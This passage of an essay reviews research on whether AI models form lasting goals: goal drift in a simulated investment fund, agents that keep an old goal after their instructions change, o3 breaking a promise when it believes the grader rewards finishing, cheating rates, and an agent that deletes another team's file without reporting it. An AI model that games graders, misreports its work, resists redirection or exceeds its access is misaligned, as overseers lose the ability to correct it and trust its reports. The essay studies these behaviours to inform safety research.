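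One possible reply is that a conscientious writer does equally good work for any decent cause, and many of the outcomes offered to the models involved saving lives. The models' work did get worse when the cause was harmful, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work for no stated cause. But Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so this result is better evidence of a trait that developers wanted than of a goal that nobody asked for.

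Models' answers to questions are also a poor guide to their choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict their choices in the final round of several games, where there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

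*Value Leakage* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Models worked more or less persistently at a task with tools depending on who would receive a donation, so they acted on a preference, at least within that task. Pessimists would have a stronger case if the same preference affected unrelated work where the prompt didn't mention a donation.

### Goal drift in a simulated fund

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having models manage a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal, set in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a run), was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one quarter of trading, and no stock served both goals.

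As the run went on, the agent received news of more successful competitors and emails from unhappy investors and staff. These messages all favoured the other goal, but none directly told the agent to change its goal. The drift score was the share of available money that the agent invested in line with its goal in a run without pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. If those shares were 80% and 60%, the score was 0.2.

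The researchers tested two Claude 3.5 models and two versions of GPT-4o. When the prompt simply stated the goal of profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, meaning the agents moved a great deal of money into low-emission companies. When the goal was to cut emissions, scores were only 0.25 to 0.37. The models may have had some preference for low emissions, but the messages in the two versions also differed, and the researchers couldn't tell which caused the gap. Telling the agents that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift in both directions. A preference that a more emphatic prompt can largely override is not much like the stubborn wanting that Soares describes.

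In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while so that it could cut emissions later, and then switch back by itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. In 240 runs, it never invested new money in the wrong companies, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few holdings it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from its goal after 16 quarters.

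Arike and colleagues then investigated why agents drifted. They replaced the record of the profit-seeking quarters with one equally long message that repeated a single fragment, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead filled the record with nonsense replies from the agent, drift increased with the number of replies. Agents therefore seem to drift mainly because they copy their own earlier behaviour, not because the instruction is far back in the text. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the relevant correlations weren't statistically significant.

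### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put newer models in charge of the same fund. Over 30 quarters of pressure, the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed essentially no drift from the goal of profit, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. These runs used a strengthened version of the firm prompt, so they don't show how the newer models would behave if the prompt stated the goal only once.

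The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, even though they could still see the original instruction. Versions that reasoned before acting resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Similarly, when Sinha and colleagues had models keep running totals, earlier mistakes in the record barely affected reasoning models.

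Another test more directly examined whether people can redirect an agent. After the models had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. Soares warned about this kind of agent, which keeps pursuing a goal after its user has withdrawn it.

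However, the old goal had come from a prompt, and the researchers changed that prompt without telling the model, which still had 15 quarters of profit-seeking in its context to copy. The reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched to the new goal. If models stuck to old goals more as they became more competent, reasoning should have made Sonnet less likely to switch.

Menon and colleagues found that a model's obedience to its system prompt was a poor guide to whether it would resist goal drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard Sonnet usually followed the user. Yet Sonnet had held to its goal for 30 quarters under indirect pressure.

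Drift can also be an improvement. In a simulated emergency room, the same researchers told agents to see insured patients first, then pressured them to treat the sickest patients first. An agent that gives in scores badly on persistence, but many people would prefer it to one that doesn't.

### Trends and predictions

Newer models drift much less from assigned goals under pressure, and those that reason recover better from a bad start. Both sides expected this, so it is little evidence for either. Managing the fund is also much simpler than the week-long software tasks that the leading models of late 2026 can finish, and nobody has yet reported results from these drift tests on those models.

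More capable models' stated preferences fit a single broad ranking better, as pessimists would expect. But a model would learn the broad order, in which saving lives beats receiving money and money beats debt, from nearly everything people write. On finer comparisons, where human writing gives less guidance, models' rankings still change with the task, and larger models aren't reliably more consistent.

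The evidence on the question that divides the two sides modestly favors the optimists, who expected a model's aims to change with the prompt and some of its general traits to last. Arike and colleagues studied only goals that came from prompts, and an agent with an aim of its own could pass their test if managing the fund gave it no reason to act on that aim. Reward-seeking would be especially hard to detect with such a test, because a model that aimed to please its grader would also give sensible answers and stick to the assigned goal.

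## Does training for task success give models a common aim?

Training models to succeed at tasks could also give them an aim like pleasing the grader. Pessimists expect this training to remove the incoherence of today's models. Optimists agree that it will make models persist within a task, but deny that it will give a model a single aim across all its runs.

### How reward selects habits

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat what earned high scores from its grader, but the algorithm uses only the score to adjust the weights, not the reason for the success. If a model repairs a calendar program and the program passes its tests, the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the pass. That could be a habit of looking for the code that handles time zones, an effort to get the customer's meetings right, or an effort to work out what the tests check.

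Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing models in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations that certain contexts can activate and that influence the model's actions. For example, a robot might have a pattern of grabbing any trash that appears near the centre of its view. These patterns gain or lose influence during training. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, adds that highly rewarding a behaviour makes the model better at it and reinforces the motivation behind it, and that both effects spread to similar tasks.

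A simple formula shows what this growth depends on. Suppose that a share *s* of a model's attempts have some trait, such as reasoning about the grader. Then, roughly,

change in *s* per round = *k* × *s*(1 − *s*) × (*R*<sub>with</sub> − *R*<sub>without</sub>)

where *R*<sub>with</sub> and *R*<sub>without</sub> are the average scores of attempts with and without the trait, and *k* sets the speed of learning. If the two averages are equal, reward neither strengthens nor weakens the trait. A trait that never appears can't spread. With the same advantage in score, a trait found in 10% of attempts spreads about nine times as fast as one found in 1%.

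The research group Geodesic calls this pattern "rich-get-richer" in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026). If it holds in real training, habits and characters a model picks up in pretraining have a head start, so the result doesn't depend only on which strategy would eventually score best.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a single pattern of adjustments to each table of weights accounts for most of the improvement in reasoning from this training. A single pattern can strengthen many habits at once, so the finding doesn't show that the model has acquired one aim.

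### One strategy for many tasks

In a discussion of 1a3orn's argument, one participant pointed out that people can be extremely coherent while playing chess, and asked why an equally coherent part of a mind couldn't come to govern the rest. 1a3orn agreed that it could, but asked why training would produce this result without aiming at it. The variety of modern training suggests a possible answer.

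Suppose that a company can afford 1,000 rounds of training, which it divides equally among several environments, each with its own kind of task. In each environment, the model can use a local habit that works only there, or it can try to please the grader, which works everywhere. It chooses between them in proportion to their strengths. The local habit starts with a strength of 1 and pleasing the grader with only 0.001. Each round multiplies the strength of that environment's local habit by 1.02. It multiplies the strength of pleasing the grader by only 1.01, but does so in every environment at once. These numbers are invented, but they give a striking result:

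| Environments | Rounds in each | Final strength of each local habit | Final strength of pleasing the grader | Attempts that aim to please the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 400 million | 21 | almost none |
| 10 | 100 | 7.2 | 21 | 74% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.2 | 21 | 95% |

The total amount of training is the same in each row. Pleasing the grader is rarer at the start and grows more slowly per round, but it ends up more common when there are many environments because every round strengthens it. *Physics of RL* uses a more careful toy model and similarly concludes that enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant, even if it is very unlikely at the start. The essay presents this as a hypothesis about real training, not as a result.

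Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures. It quantifies how features of training make a trait more or less common. The researchers, led by Teun van der Weij, checked it against several training set-ups and models. The framework can describe how traits spread in the measured runs, but this doesn't establish that reward-seeking will become dominant in a leading company's next run.

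The toy calculation also assumes that practice in one environment strengthens the strategy in all the others. If a model learned to please its programming grader and its medical grader separately, it would only have gained two more habits, each limited to one kind of task.

Another difficulty is that doing what the user asked for also works in nearly every environment, so varied training should strengthen that strategy as well as pleasing the grader. Suppose both strategies earn full marks on 98 tasks in 100, and on the other two a faulty test rewards only the model that tries to please the grader. That model's average score is then higher by 0.02. This advantage is small but steady, and developers could shrink it by fixing the tests. It might disappear if guessing what graders want takes effort and sometimes goes wrong.

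The argument from variety therefore gives a reason to expect general strategies, but a much weaker reason to expect reward-seeking in particular. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that avoids unnecessary reasoning about means and ends, but adds that the same reasons make several related aims plausible.

### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

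Whenever a grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what the developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these aims by changing what models believed about their graders.

The researchers could have stated the grader's wishes in the prompt, but capable models may recognise this as a test. When they showed GPT-5.5 that a grader and a user wanted different things, it treated the difference as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. They therefore trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that presented the false belief as fact. The documents described what people and graders preferred but not how AI systems behaved, so that the models couldn't simply copy that behaviour.

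They started with matters of programming style that have no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. One copy of a model learned that graders reward double quotation marks while users prefer single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed its grader liked, the model was putting the grader's preference ahead of the user's. The disagreement between graders and users matters because a model that learned only what graders like might assume that users like it too. In early experiments without the disagreement, models did make this kind of assumption.

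To check the method on models whose aims were already known, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership, though the strength of the trend varied between sets. Preferences between two parties other than the grader, such as users and leadership, changed little. If later versions had simply become better at applying what they read, these preferences might have grown stronger too.

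A more troubling test involved honesty. The model had made an explicit promise to a supervisor and could finish a programming task only by breaking that promise. In one condition, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, they said that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. Each condition had about 300 runs.

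| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The early version's odds of breaking the promise roughly doubled when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, while the late version's odds rose by a factor of about 68. The late version often wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing what the grader rewarded.

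The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw the documents. So reading that the grader rewarded finishing changed little, and most of the difference came from reading that it rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more prominent in general and so lowered both rates. This makes each rate harder to interpret on its own, but it doesn't explain why the gap between them grew so much.

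Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Before such training, gpt-oss-120b's behaviour shifted by an average of 33 percentage points towards what it believed the grader wanted. In versions that others had trained to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points. Learning one way of fooling a grader may therefore lead a model to give more weight to graders in general.

The results are limited to unreleased versions of one company's model, from one run, and nearly all the tests involve programming. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property a model has in a certain range of situations, and say that a model might reason about graders in programming tasks but rely on other habits in conversation. The models sometimes didn't recall the invented beliefs while working on a task. The two sets of documents may also have differed in some way the researchers didn't notice.

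In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no increase in reward-seeking. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or the invented beliefs may have influenced its behaviour less. But the result is a good reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always turns models into reward-seekers.

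Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence from a newer model. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 had internal representations connected with graders, and that suppressing them during training changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. So the model was using these representations to earn some of its reward. This doesn't show that it would side with a grader against a user. Showing that would require the same kind of conflict that the o3 experiment created.

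### Capability, training choices and cheating

Greater capability does not seem to be enough to make models do what people ask, since cheating rates also differ widely between developers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, lists how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

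OpenAI's cheap model did nearly as well as its flagship, which fits the view that the developer's choices matter a great deal. But the list can't separate the effect of those choices from the effect of capability, because the models differ in both. A comparison over time is more suggestive. Højmark and colleagues report that METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. That model was more capable than most of the earlier ones, so capability alone had not prevented cheating. Later that year, its successor was near the bottom of Gray Swan's list. Some of the improvement may come from the difference between the tests, but a change in training is a natural explanation for the rest.

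Not all cheating is reward-seeking. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent may have been trying to please a grader, but it could equally have been too focused on the user's request, or just careless.

A model that rarely cheats may still care about pleasing graders. If it believes that graders punish cheating, then avoiding it is the best way to please them. Tests may also undercount cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an automatic monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, and describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

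Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a model penalised for the cheating a monitor detects may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. They instead let the model learn from the detected cheating, but only in a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, deleting these weights also prevented cheating that the monitors had missed, so the detected and undetected cheating seem to have relied on some of the same mechanisms. This modestly supports the pessimists' idea that separate acts of cheating can come from one general habit, but it also suggests that developers may be able to remove such a habit.

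Training can spread good traits too. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness during reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behaviour on dozens of tests, including some in fields the training hadn't covered. The improvement persisted when testers tried to undermine it. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) obtained similar results with a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, after only 100 steps of training. The effect was much weaker in two other models, perhaps because the training data wasn't good enough or those models had less room to improve.

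These findings help the optimists' case because they show that a trait developers chose can spread across contexts. Pessimists can ask whether the model has become truthful or has only learned that graders like truthfulness. The experiment with opposed beliefs could help answer that, because a model that had become truthful should stay truthful after learning that graders reward something else.

### Preferences beyond the current instruction

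The aim of pleasing the current task's grader ends with the run. A preference about what happens afterwards would be closer to the lasting goal that worries pessimists. 1a3orn and an opponent argued about whether models have such preferences. The opponent held that the first widely used reasoning agents had a recognisable character, including a liking for completing tasks, that belonged to the model and not just to one run. 1a3orn replied that models don't try to get more tasks, and mostly try to carry out the current instruction.

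In response, the opponent cited experiments on two models that had ruled out other explanations for the models' behaviour one at a time, including confusion and simple obedience to instructions. Some of the behaviour still made sense only if the models cared about something beyond the current run. The opponent also mentioned further tests in which models gave up reward in the current run, and expected training on tasks lasting weeks to teach models to care about longer periods.

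Both could be right about what they had observed. A model may show a preference about later events when an experimenter builds a situation that brings it out, but hardly ever act on it in ordinary work. 1a3orn's observation is mainly evidence against a strong, general wish for more tasks, and is weaker evidence against preferences that only certain situations bring out. A model that cared only about its present score would not have given up reward, as models did in some of the tests. In July 2026, during a break-in by OpenAI agents at another company, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

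### Pleasing graders and changing the world

A model that always tried to please its grader would have the same aim in every context, but its behaviour could look inconsistent. It would keep or break its promises depending on whether it thought the grader valued honesty or finished work. A questionnaire might record this as a change of preferences. So optimists can't rule out such an aim just because a model's choices change with the prompt, as they did in the experiments on stated preferences.

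Pleasing the grader may not be quite one aim, however. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research points out that models don't always have a single grader in mind. In many environments, they reason about a literal grader and search for it, but Schoen writes that they also think more generally about what sort of grader a task is likely to have. Like "do whatever this prompt asks", "please whoever grades this" leads a model to pursue different outcomes in different situations.

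A model with a lasting goal about the world, such as controlling as many computers as possible, would have a reason to care what happened after its run ended, and copies that shared the goal would have a reason to help each other. A model that aimed only for a high score on its present task would have neither reason, and whoever controls the grader could redirect the model. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

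Such a model could still be dangerous. Højmark and colleagues warn that its behaviour is hard to predict when no grader is present, and that a flawed grader will lead it to produce work that only looks right. In the extreme, it might try to take control of the scoring. A model might also please graders to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to its weights. It would then have no reason to keep pleasing them once they lost their power over it. The experiment with o3 can't distinguish this motive from a desire for reward for its own sake.

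Pessimists can claim that they expected training for capability to strengthen a general aim nobody had asked for, and that it did so in at least one leading company's model. This result supports their view better than longer time horizons do, because optimists had less reason to expect it. But pessimists can't claim that the effect is universal, given the result with Olmo, or that it amounts to a lasting goal about the world. Optimists can claim that what o3 aimed for depended on the situation, and that companies have trained some very capable models that rarely cheat. The optimists' case would be stronger if those models also stopped siding with graders over users when the two conflict.
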